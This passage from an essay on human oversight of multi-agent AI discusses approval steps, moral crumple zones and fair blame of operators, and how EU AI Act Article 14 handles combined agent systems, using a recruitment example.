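The case for approval is strongest when there are few requests. An operator who spends six seconds on each of 200 requests could instead spend the same 20 minutes examining ten requests for two minutes each. This helps only if the dangerous requests are among the ten. With several agents, the software should therefore select combinations of actions for review as well as single ones, since two changes to the same database can be harmless separately but harmful together. Mitchell and colleagues also see a role for approval. They propose that an agent wait for explicit verification before it takes a consequential step, and perhaps offer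 alternatives instead of one plan to accept or reject.

### The moral crumple zone

An approval step also records that a person agreed, whether or not that person was really in control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studies how blame can fall on someone who had only limited control over an automated system. Its cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of an Air France Airbus in 2009. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

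Having several subsystems can make it more likely that a person is blamed for an outcome they did not knowingly choose. If a ship arrives late, the log may show that the route planner proposed a safe speed, the engine manager held the speed it received and the officer pressed "approve". All three entries are true, but together they suggest that the officer chose to be late, because they omit that no display compared the arrival time with the deadline. A fairer log would also record what the officer could see and which rule produced the speed.

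Operators are sometimes rightly to blame. In Tempe, the operator was looking at her phone, although Uber had also left her as the main safeguard. A reasonable test is whether the person had the time, information, competence, authority and working controls to prevent the harm. It is fair to blame someone who had all of these and ignored the danger, but if any was missing, investigators should look at whoever designed the job.

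An employer can apply the same test before anyone starts work. Doing so is closer to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant by tracing. They intended tracing mainly to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, and only secondarily to identify who is to blame.

### Article 14 and systems of several agents

Article 14 of the EU AI Act turns some of these needs into legal duties by requiring companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output and stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse the output. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether anyone can realistically do all this for every decision.

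These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. According to the National Law Review, the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027. This group includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in its notice *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

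The EU AI Act applies to each "AI system" and does not define "agent". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that earlier legal scholars found the Act's assumptions fit agents poorly. The Act treats AI systems as separate products with stable risks and assigns fixed roles to the companies involved, whereas agents adapt, delegate tasks and act through other software. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

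In recruitment, assessing each system alone could miss a problem caused by using them together. AI that screens and ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act. Suppose an employer buys one system to shortlist 20 applicants and a separate calendar tool that fills ten interview slots as quickly as possible by offering them to whoever replies first. If five of the ten strongest applicants are at work and reply too late, the employer interviews five weaker ones instead.

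The shortlist was accurate and the calendar tool filled every slot, so each tool could pass its own assessment. A person who reviewed the shortlist carefully would also find nothing wrong. The calendar tool may not count as high-risk by itself, and then Article 14 would not require human oversight of it. If one company sold both tools as a single system, an assessment could cover them together, but here only the employer knows that they are connected.

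Nannini and colleagues advise companies to start by listing an agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Such a list would include the calendar tool, but it wouldn't show what the two systems do together. To find out, the employer could run both systems several times with the same 20 applicants, changing only the hour at which each applicant replies. If the choice of interviewees changes, the combined system is responding to reply times, which the employer never meant to matter.
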